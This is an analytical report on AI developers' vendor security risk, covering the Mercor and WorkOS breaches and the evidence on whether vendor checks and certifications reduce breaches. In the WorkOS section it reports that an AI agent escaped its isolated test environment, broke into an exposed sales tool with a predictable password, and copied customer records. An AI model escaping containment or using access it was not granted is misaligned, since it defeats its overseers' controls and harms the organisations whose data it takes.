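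Mercor sells to many of these rivals at once and presents that as an advantage. Foody writes that its work for AI labs and for ordinary businesses draws on the same experts and methods, and adds, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He may mean only general skill at writing tests, but a security reviewer should still ask what Mercor's staff carry from one customer's project to the next.

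Acquisitions can also undo a developer's precautions. A developer that used Deeptune partly to keep a project away from Mercor would have lost that separation in July, even if Deeptune kept its promises.

### The Mercor breach

The breach began on March 24, 2026, with the malicious versions of LiteLLM. Their code searched each computer that ran it for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what it found to the attackers. Even honest audits of LiteLLM probably would not have prevented the attack.

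The malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to March 30, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), on file with Massachusetts. The intruder most likely kept access because the stolen credentials still worked after the malicious software was gone. To shut the intruder out, Mercor would have had to find and replace every credential the software could have read.

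The notice confirms that the intruder downloaded data. Most of the more alarming details come from people suing Mercor or from the hacking group Lapsus$, which claimed responsibility for the theft and began auctioning the data.

| | What Mercor has said | What others have claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' data | The intruder took sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 people affected; a 211-gigabyte user database; about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
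| Source code | Nothing in its public account | 939 gigabytes |
| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Datasets and details of secret projects |
| Total | No figure | Up to four terabytes |

The two accounts of workers' data may both be accurate, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. The total amount of data stolen is less certain. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, but thieves trying to sell data have a reason to exaggerate. Lapsus$ did publish samples, which *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes as apparent Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

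The claims about training methods matter most to AI developers but have the least evidence. The Next Web reported that the breach may have exposed how developers choose data, how they tell people to label it, and what they are trying to teach their models. Nobody has publicly shown that a rival obtained any of this information.

In its account of the breach, Mercor (2026) says customers lost little because many of them work on their own platforms. That is plausible, and Larkfield's customer chose the same arrangement for its medical conversations. But it protects only the data that stays on those platforms. Mercor would still need to know which experts each customer wanted, and its staff would discuss projects in messages and support tickets.

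Developers' material may also have leaked through screenshots. Workers allege that Mercor monitored their computers, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists screenshots among the material exposed. If a contractor had a developer's grading guide open when the monitoring software took a screenshot, Mercor would have had a copy of that page even if the developer never sent it one. A developer that keeps work on its own platform should therefore also ask what the vendor installs on its workers' computers.

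Mercor's fixes after its breach included replacing credentials regularly, tightening network controls and adding round-the-clock detection and response. OpenAI's published terms already require vendors to monitor their systems continuously, so a customer could reasonably ask why Mercor added round-the-clock detection only after the breach. Mercor may have had some other monitoring before then, and its contract with OpenAI is private.

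### Meta left and OpenAI stayed

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources cited in Wired's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Wired also reported that other large labs were reconsidering their work with the company. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Anthropic made no public comment at the time.

Teiss's *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended its relationship with Mercor after a security review. 茄子's July article still described it as a pause, but in both accounts Meta had not returned.

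A pause is most useful while an intruder may still be in the vendor's systems. Mercor said the intruder's access had ended four days before news of Meta's pause appeared, but Meta may not have been able to confirm that so soon. The pause also stopped Meta from sending new material to a company that had just been breached. It could not recover anything already stolen, and it presumably delayed projects that needed Mercor's experts.

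Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's choice was just as careful or was careless, because neither company has published what it sent to Mercor or what its investigation found. The choice might have been just as careful if the work was on OpenAI's own platform and OpenAI had replaced every credential that Mercor held.

OpenAI was much harder on Mixpanel than on Mercor, dropping the analytics vendor after a breach that exposed mostly contact details. This may be because analytics software is easier to replace than expert doctors. Cursor similarly stopped running models on Fireworks after its breach, and many other companies host models. But several of Scale AI's customers moved their work elsewhere when they worried that Meta would learn what they were ordering, so developers can leave a labelling vendor if they want to. OpenAI may instead have concluded that it had lost little at Mercor.

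### Mercor's business since the breach

Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months that included the breach. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had told investors it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice its October 2025 valuation. Mercor closed a $750 million round at that valuation on November 10. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares, but Mercor has not disclosed how much, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

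Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. If Meta had stopped working with Mercor, this claim presumably covered only the labs that stayed. Outlook Business also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers.

These figures show that Mercor kept growing after the breach, but it may still have lost revenue. Suppose Meta had supplied a fifth of Mercor's revenue (the true share isn't public). A company that doubles every four months would replace the lost revenue in less than six weeks, though it would still be a fifth smaller than if Meta had stayed. In a slower market, recovering from the same loss could take years.

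The lawsuits could still be expensive. The first came on April 1, and there were at least seven proposed class actions by late April. Some cover more than the breach. BHRRC's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes allegations that Mercor used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that might belong to other companies. If that last claim were true, a developer could have unknowingly bought another company's trade secrets. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

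Even if Mercor had to pay $5,000 to each of 40,000 people, it would owe $200 million, or 1% of its valuation. Investors could easily accept that risk. The lawsuits also concern workers' data, so they would not compensate a developer whose training methods leaked.

Another labelling company, Sama, failed in November 2026, though apparently not because of a breach. Sama, a former contractor to Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating and blames lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Customers of a vendor in liquidation should get their data back or have it deleted while the vendor still has staff who know where it is.

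The Mercor case suggests to vendors' managers that a fast-growing company with scarce experts may lose one large customer and pay some legal fees after a breach. That penalty is too weak to make up for low liability caps. The penalty might be much stronger for a vendor that customers can easily replace, as Mixpanel found. One case isn't conclusive, particularly since Mercor's customers may have stayed because they knew the damage was small.

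### What developers publish about vendor security

AI developers' safety frameworks treat vendors mainly as places where someone could steal a model. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, requires the company to document how its more dangerous models will meet its security standard when they run in a partner's environment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. Neither would have required a developer to explain how it protected a grading guide held by Mercor.

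Risk reports have a similar gap because they assess how much harm a developer's models could do. A cloud host that stores model weights is relevant to that assessment. A labelling firm usually isn't, though it could be if a dishonest worker there could plant harmful training examples.

A share prospectus, such as the one Anthropic issued in 2026, must disclose material risks, which can include a breach at a vendor, but US rules do not require it to explain how the company checks its vendors. An annual report must also state whether the company has processes to oversee cybersecurity risks from outside service providers. A company could satisfy that rule with a few general sentences, without naming a vendor or giving the number of inspections. Anthropic's first annual report is likely to come in 2027.

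Outsiders can verify only parts of how AI developers apply these controls. They can read OpenAI's standard terms and its list of 19 companies, and they can find some breaches in notices to state governments, such as Mercor's letter. But they can't see how many vendors a developer has rejected, how often it grants exceptions, or whether anyone has used a right to audit. A developer could publish all three each year without naming any vendor.

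### The breach at WorkOS

WorkOS sells software that lets companies' employees log in to other applications. *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Perplexity among its customers. Intruders who took over such a service might be able to enter several AI developers' systems at once.

WorkOS said in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that it had found no evidence that anyone had reached its live login services. The stolen records came from a tool its sales team used. They contained customers' contact details, summaries of calls and Slack conversations, and information about how customers used WorkOS products.

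The intruder was an AI agent that escaped from its isolated environment while a security researcher was testing it, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The agent found the sales tool on the public internet and got in with a predictable password meant for software development. It first entered on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30. The tool had no limit on how fast anyone could request records, and WorkOS noticed only after the copying had finished.

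An independent forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible. The researcher says they deleted the data and shared it with nobody, which is harder to verify.

WorkOS has not named the affected customers, so there is no public evidence that the agent took any AI developer's records. If it did, the main danger would be a convincing phishing email that quoted a real support conversation. The case also shows that a shared vendor's security can fail outside its main product. An audit of the login service might well have left out an old sales tool, but an external scan could have found it.

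Northflank and Trigger.dev, two other companies that sell services to software developers, also disclosed hacks that week (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*).

### Ways to share less

A developer that can't check its vendors quickly enough can reduce what those vendors could lose. It has four main ways to do this, each with a drawback.

| Change | What it protects | Main cost |
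|---|---|---|
| Use fewer vendors | Allows a closer check of each one | Higher prices, fewer specialists, and a larger loss if one vendor fails |
| Keep the work on the developer's systems | Conversations, guides and answers | Building the platform and managing thousands of outside accounts |
| Split or disguise tasks | The overall plan | More administration, extra work and poorer answers |
| Bring the work in-house | Keeps material away from vendors altogether | Hiring, less variety of expertise, and staff who may not want the job |

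A developer that uses fewer vendors can spend more on checking each one. With $1 million a year, it can spend $2,000 on each of 500 vendors or $10,000 on each of 100. The larger sum might pay for someone to inspect the system that matters instead of reading a questionnaire. But each remaining vendor would hold more of the developer's secrets and know that it was harder to replace.

Having experts work in the developer's own systems is probably the best choice for most expert grading. Larkfield's doctors could work in a browser window that did not let them download or copy anything, and the developer could close an account itself when a doctor left. But the developer would have to support thousands of people it did not employ, and each account would give a thief another way in. An intruder used an Uber vendor's credentials to take driving-licence records from Uber's own storage. The developer's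 systems therefore need narrow permissions and limits on how much one account can read.

Splitting a project among vendors can make losing all of it less likely without reducing the average loss. Suppose a developer divides a grading guide equally among three vendors, each with a 4% chance of a breach this year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of losing at least one part is about 11.5%, up from 4% with a single vendor, but the chance of losing all three parts is only about one in 16,000. The breaches may not be independent, because all three vendors could install the same malicious version of LiteLLM. The developer still expects to lose 4% of the guide on average, so splitting is worthwhile mainly when the whole guide reveals much more than its parts.

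A developer could also hide its name from the graders or mix in decoy tasks. If a fifth of all tasks were decoys, it would pay for 25% more tasks to get the same number of real answers. Graders might still recognise the model from its style, and they might do worse work if they didn't know what the answers were for.

**In-house work.** Suppose Larkfield's first 900 doctors each worked five hours a week. The developer could get the same 4,500 hours by employing about 113 full-time doctors, but it would struggle to cover as many specialities and would have to pay them even when no medical project was running.

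Using existing staff may cause other problems. Meta drafted engineers to label data, and *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes the 6,500-person unit as in open revolt. In-house data can also leak. Meta halted a programme that collected detailed records of its employees' work for AI training after the data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

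Developers have a further reason to limit what outsiders see when the material includes users' conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 over the review of chats by people at outside companies. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. Using a secure vendor would not resolve their complaint, because they object to the sharing itself. Instead of sharing chats, a developer could pay experts to write realistic questions, although these might miss the odd and badly worded ones that real users ask.

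## Whether vendor risk management reduces breaches

Even a developer that shares as little as it can will have vendors to check, and its security staff could spend that time on its own systems instead. The case for spending it on vendors has four premises:

1. The checks measure real security.
2. Customers act on the results.
3. Vendors improve because of the checks and the contract clauses.
4. The breaches that happen pass through what the checks cover.

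Vendor checks should reduce breaches if breaches come through the kinds of weakness the checks look for, the checks find those weaknesses, customers complain about what the checks find, and vendors fix what customers complain about. The effect shrinks quickly if each condition is only partly true. If each held half the time, the programme would prevent about one breach in 16.

A developer couldn't see an effect that small in its own records, and would struggle to see a much larger one. A developer with 500 vendors, each with a 3% yearly risk of a breach, would expect 15 vendor breaches a year. A programme that prevented a quarter of them would reduce that to about 11, but chance often moves the yearly total up or down by four. A researcher would need a year of data on roughly 7,000 vendors with the programme and 7,000 without it to detect the difference reliably.

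### How often breaches involve a vendor

The telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the best-known yearly counts of breaches. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data. Third parties were involved in 30% of the 12,195 confirmed breaches that Verizon (2025) analysed, double the previous year's share. The share was 48% of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

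Similarly, the insurer Resilience attributed 31% of 2024 cyber insurance claims to third-party risks, according to CeFPro Connect. Those claims may include outages in which nobody stole any data, so the figure isn't a share of breaches.

Verizon defines third-party involvement more broadly than most people would expect. According to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), Verizon's lead author said the 2025 figure includes flaws in software. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) describes three kinds of case in the 2026 figure: the vendor supplied software, hosted the victim's data, or was connected to the victim's network.

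If a developer buys a program, ignores an update for three months and is then hacked through the old version, the breach may count as a third-party breach. The developer could have prevented it by installing the update, but not by sending the software maker a questionnaire.

The sector figures suggest that these software cases matter a great deal:

| Sector | Breaches that began with a software flaw | Breaches involving a third party |
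|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 20% | 32% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 34% |
| Education | 34% | 40% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 61% |

The sectors rank in the same order in both columns. Banks have fewer third-party breaches than manufacturers, perhaps partly because regulators make banks check their vendors. But the first column shows that intruders also used software flaws much less often against financial companies.

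### Why a rising share does not show that checks fail

The share of breaches that come through vendors can rise even if the number of vendor breaches doesn't. For example, if 30 breaches came through vendors and 70 were direct, and companies then improved their own defences so that direct breaches fell to 33, the vendor share would rise from 30% to 48%. Attackers may also respond to better defences by going after vendors instead, as TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience* argues. Vendor breaches would then rise even if vendors were as secure as before.

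Companies also use more vendors than they used to. If a company doubles its vendors while its checks cut the risk at each one by a quarter, its vendor breaches will rise by 50% instead of doubling.

Raw counts have the same problems. IBM (2026) reports that major supply-chain and third-party breaches quadrupled in five years, but we can't tell from that how many vendor relationships there were or how many companies checked their vendors. In Verizon's data, the number of third-party breaches almost tripled in a year, from about 3,700 to at least 10,500. But almost a hundred organisations contribute cases to Verizon, and the total number of breaches it analysed also rose by more than 80%.

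None of this is evidence that the checks work. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare companies that had the checks or controls with similar companies that didn't.

### Do security controls prevent incidents?

Vendor checks can prevent breaches only if the controls they ask about prevent them, and at first sight the data suggests they don't. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms that answered a compulsory government survey in 2020 and 2021. The survey asked which of 20 controls each firm used and whether it had had to handle an attack in the past 12 months. After adjusting for size, industry and use of online services, the researchers found that each extra control was associated with an increase of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of an incident.

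The controls almost certainly didn't cause the incidents. Many firms buy security after an attack, and firms that attract attackers have more reason to buy it.

The researchers tried to remove both problems with an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects a firm's incidents only by changing how many controls the firm has. They used answers to a question about guidance that Israel's cyber directorate issued in June 2017, about two years before the incidents in the survey. All 993 firms knew of the guidance, and 384 said they had fully implemented it.

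They then looked at six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. The estimate can be rebuilt in three steps:

1. Firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely than similar firms to have all six controls.
2. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident.
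3. If the controls explain that whole difference, having all six lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 points.

For the riskiest firms, which were large and sold through the internet, that would be a fall from 80% to 42%.

This is an enormous effect for six ordinary precautions, and I would not rely on the exact size.

The 95% margin of error runs from an 81-point fall to a 5-point rise. The firms that followed the guidance were probably more vigilant in general, so they may have trained staff better and configured their systems more carefully. The estimated effect of the six controls includes any benefit from those practices. The survey also counted failed attacks as "incidents" if staff had to deal with them, so an incident could be much less serious than a breach.

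Even so, the direction is plausible, and two hospital studies that Gandal and colleagues cite fit the same explanation. In one, US hospitals that invested in security had more breaches. In the other, researchers separated early investment from investment made after a breach, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a breach later.

The Israeli estimate also gives a rough idea of what a vendor programme could achieve. If a developer's demands led one vendor in ten to adopt all six controls, the share of vendors with an incident would fall by about 3.8 percentage points, or 19 vendors out of 500. If every vendor already had the controls, or only claimed to have adopted them, the demands would prevent no incidents.

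### What a correlation of −0.15 would mean

Some surveys ask what security staff consider important instead of what their organisations do. Aiello (2024), in *Prescriptive Zero Trust*, surveyed organisations about security controls, including how they ranked them. If a survey like this found a correlation of −0.15 between an organisation's ranking of vendor assessments and whether it had had a breach, that would not by itself show that vendor assessments protect organisations, because the ranking doesn't measure whether an organisation carries them out.

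A correlation of −0.15 between having had a breach and the rank an organisation gives vendor assessments would not show that the assessments reduce breaches. If 1 is the top rank, the negative correlation means that organisations with breaches ranked vendor assessments higher, most likely because a breach had made them worry about vendors. The relationship would also be weak, accounting for only about 2% of the variation. And an organisation can rank vendor assessments first without ever carrying one out.

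If higher numbers on the scale meant greater importance instead, organisations that valued assessments would have had slightly fewer breaches. That still wouldn't show that the assessments prevented any, because those organisations may have been more careful in general.

### Breaches that nobody counts

Outcome studies also depend on companies noticing and reporting their breaches. Legal Support Network's *How to reduce your cyber risk through Cyber Essentials Plus* describes a regulator's review of 40 law firms, which found seven significant incidents that firms had a duty to report but did not.

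Victims of vendor breaches are even harder to count. BriefGlance's *Third-Party Breach Report Reveals Growing Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* says the rating firm Black Kite found 719 named victims of 136 major third-party incidents in 2025 and estimated that another 26,000 affected companies were never named. By that estimate, a researcher who relied on public names would have found fewer than 3% of the victims.

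If a study counts only the breaches that vendors notice and report, vendors with better security can appear to have more breaches. Suppose 5% of certified vendors have a breach and 80% of those notice and report it, while 8% of uncertified vendors have a breach and 40% of those notice and report it. The researcher would see a rate of 4% among certified vendors and 3.2% among the others, and might conclude that certification does harm. Certified vendors could also have more to lose by reporting, which would bias the result the other way.

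### ISO 27001 and later breaches

A paper by PECB, a certification body, argues that none of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 happened at a company with an ISO 27001 certificate. PECB benefits when companies seek certificates, but the more serious problem is that few companies had one, only about 24,000 worldwide in 2014 by PECB's own figures. If 5% of large companies were certified and certification had no effect on breaches, a list of 20 large breaches would still have about a 36% chance of including no certified company.

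A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024, and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention. Studying breaches can show which controls failed, but not whether certified organisations have fewer breaches, because every organisation in the sample had one. Ten certified organisations among the 40, for example, would be a good result for ISO 27001 if half of all similar organisations were certified, but a bad one if only a tenth were.

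Other researchers have looked at security itself instead of breaches. According to Gandal and colleagues, a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators found that ISO 27001 had mixed effects on technical security. A UK survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical controls. With so few organisations, the true share could easily be 30% or 55%. But the result makes sense, because ISO 27001 lets a company accept a risk that a fixed list of controls would require it to fix.

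These results may not carry over to SOC 2, because the two audits are so different.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself, someone at board level signs the answers, and an outside body reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

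The usual evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations make far fewer insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency behind the scheme, has since given a figure of 92%, which comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification.

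Such data can't prove that the scheme improved security, because organisations choose whether to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had done so, and they may well have been unusually careful already. In a UK government speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister nevertheless said the data could now "prove" the improvement.

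This selection bias probably explains some of the difference but not all of it. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and that 1% of careful organisations and 9% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 70% of certified organisations and 40% of uncertified ones are careful, the certified group will make 41% fewer claims. A 78% difference would require a much sharper division, such as 90% of certified organisations being careful and only 10% of uncertified ones.

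The insurance may explain some of the rest. Certified organisations get the policy free, and it pays at most £25,000. Some told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had better cover, so after an attack they might claim on that instead. Organisations may also be more likely to remember insurance they pay for. The free policy covers only organisations with a turnover under £20 million, so the claims provide little evidence about large vendors.

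Pye Tait Consulting did not try to measure whether certification changed the number of attacks. Attacks may be rare, and organisations may not want to disclose them. Its evaluation relied mainly on surveys of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Certification bodies sent the survey to many of the holders. Only about 6% of the uncertified organisations that interviewers phoned took part.

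Among certified organisations, 82% were confident that the controls protected them from common threats. Uncertified organisations were similarly confident in their own understanding of security, but Pye Tait Consulting thought they were probably overconfident. Confidence is poor evidence that the controls work if organisations without them feel just as safe.

Since 2014, the UK has required Cyber Essentials certification for some central government contracts, and 35% of holders said this was the main reason they first got certified. A researcher may be able to run a better test by comparing these holders' insurance claims with those of organisations that volunteered. If the organisations that had to get certified also made very few claims, it would be much harder to attribute the volunteers' low number of claims to their carefulness.

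US states adopted breach-notification laws in different years, which allowed a somewhat similar comparison. The Carnegie Mellon economists estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6%, a far smaller effect than the Cyber Essentials figures. The two measure different things, but the gap fits a tendency for effects to look smaller when researchers have a better comparison group.

### Customers that required it of others

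The minister also said that organisations that require third parties to have Cyber Essentials have fewer third-party incidents. Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation, which the government published the same day, offers little support for this. Of 315 organisations that used the scheme to manage vendor risk and answered the question, 8% (about 25) had noticed a fall in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't say. Few of those that noticed a fall could have known what caused it.

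The most encouraging case is St. James's Place, a British wealth manager. It required more than 2,800 independent businesses that give financial advice under its brand to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification. More than 1,600 of them went through the process in six months. In an interview published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, the wealth manager's head of cybersecurity said incidents had fallen by around 80% since 2023 and credited the certification.

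This is closer to vendor risk management than the insurance data is, because a customer imposed the requirement on businesses that might not have chosen it. An 80% fall across so many businesses is unlikely to be chance unless the number of incidents was very small. But St. James's Place ran training, webinars and regional events at the same time, and any of these could have helped. It may also have introduced the requirement after an unusually bad year, in which case incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

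The firm could learn more by using data it presumably already has to compare incidents during those six months at the 1,600 businesses that got certified early with incidents at the other 1,200. The early group may have been more motivated, but both groups would have faced the same attackers and had access to the same training.

The advice businesses carry the St. James's Place name and sell its products, so they could hardly refuse the programme. An AI developer would find it hard to copy, because its vendors can sell to its rivals instead.

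SysGroup, an IT company, reports that the UK government cites the 80% figure in material for the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which asks large companies to require Cyber Essentials of their vendors. SysGroup also points out that St. James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the basic certificate, which involves no technical test.

### Do customers act on what they learn?

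Certificates seem to influence buying. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 61% of Cyber Essentials holders said they were more likely to choose a certified vendor, though only 15% had made certification mandatory. These holders are probably more attentive to vendor security than most customers. The UK government's 2023 survey of businesses found that 13% of all businesses and 55% of large ones had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate vendors.

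The checks are often short. Cyber Essentials holders that checked vendors spent an average of 264 minutes on each uncertified one, and said a vendor's certificate saved them 58 minutes. That is enough time to read a questionnaire and ask a few follow-up questions, but not to find Larkfield's exempt service account unless someone already suspects that it exists.

One large business told Pye Tait Consulting that its certification had never let it skip questions on a customer's questionnaire. If customers ask every vendor the same questions and buy regardless of the answers, a vendor gains little by improving them.

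There is also direct evidence that vendors leave known faults in place. Verizon reports that only 23% of third-party organisations fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. The organisations resolved half of the individual faults within a month, which means many vendors did respond quickly to at least some of them. They took almost eight months to resolve half of the faults involving weak passwords and excessive permissions.

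### JPMorgan Chase's complaint about yearly checks

One of the strongest criticisms of vendor checks comes from JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, which has far more bargaining power than most customers. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, its chief information security officer (Opet, 2025) wrote that the bank's vendors had suffered a number of incidents over the previous three years, and that it had had to cut off some of them. He wanted "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of reliance on annual compliance checks.

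Opet objects mainly to how online software connects to its customers' systems. Companies used to keep outside connections away from their most sensitive systems. Now an employee can give an AI calendar assistant a token, a kind of digital key, that lets it read the company's email. Anyone who steals the token can read the email too. The customer takes on this risk even if the assistant's maker has an excellent audit report.

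This challenges the assumption that breaches happen through the things that vendor checks cover. The AI cases give Opet some support. Mercor's breach began with a malicious update to free software, and the attack on Cursor's users depended on credentials in records that Cursor had shared.

Opet also criticises competition that rewards vendors for releasing features before they are secure, and reliance on a few large providers whose failure would affect everyone. He suggests that customers run vendors' software on their own systems or in their own cloud accounts, and reject risky connections until vendors offer something better.

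The letter is testimony from an experienced customer, but it gives no figures. A bank with 1,000 vendors and a 2% yearly risk of a breach at each would expect about 60 vendor breaches in three years. Its security chief could complain about those 60 even if the bank's checks had prevented another 20.

Defenders of vendor checks can also reply that most attackers use ordinary methods. Among breaches in Verizon's 2026 data where analysts knew how the intruder first got in, 31% began with a software flaw and 13% with stolen or misused credentials. Prompt updates and multi-factor login are aimed at these problems. Cyber Essentials is also meant for common attacks, and the NCSC's guide to using it with vendors is based on the idea that a basic standard across many companies is worth having. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page goes too far in saying that the scheme helps protect against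 almost all cyber threats. Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation says it does not address more advanced, targeted attacks, which a vendor holding an AI developer's secrets might well face.

Opet and these defenders disagree less than they seem to. He wants better proof that controls work, and the basic lists include many of the controls he would want proof of.

### Specific requirements and general paperwork

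The evidence is noticeably better for requirements that name a technical control than for general promises about security:

| What the customer asks for | Best evidence that it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Particular controls, such as prompt updates and two-factor login | The Israeli estimate of a 38-point fall in incidents | Wide margin of error; vigilant firms may differ in other ways |
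| Particular controls, tested by an assessor | The 80% fall at St. James's Place | No comparison group; training at the same time |
| A certificate for managing security well | Mixed results for Norwegian grid operators | Says little about breaches |
| Questionnaire answers | Some answers predict insurance claims | Prediction doesn't show that asking made anyone safer |

Some laboratory-style evidence also supports technical controls. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation which found that the Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, while none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence about those vulnerabilities, but attackers are likely to concentrate on whatever the controls miss.

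Paperwork may still help indirectly, for example when a questionnaire prompts a vendor to fix a fault. Certification may have a similar effect, since about three-quarters of Cyber Essentials holders said they had taken steps beyond the required controls.

The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes lists of recommended controls, takes a similar view. Its *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends enforcing multi-factor login, removing inactive accounts and writing security practices into vendor contracts. Larkfield's customer could make the first two easy to check with a contract clause requiring a monthly list of accounts that are inactive or exempt from multi-factor login.

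A specific requirement also has to be stricter than what vendors already do. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, and took a median of 43 days to do so. A vendor could be slower than that median and still meet OpenAI's general 60-day deadline, but the 15-day deadline for professional-services vendors would require many companies to fix flaws faster.
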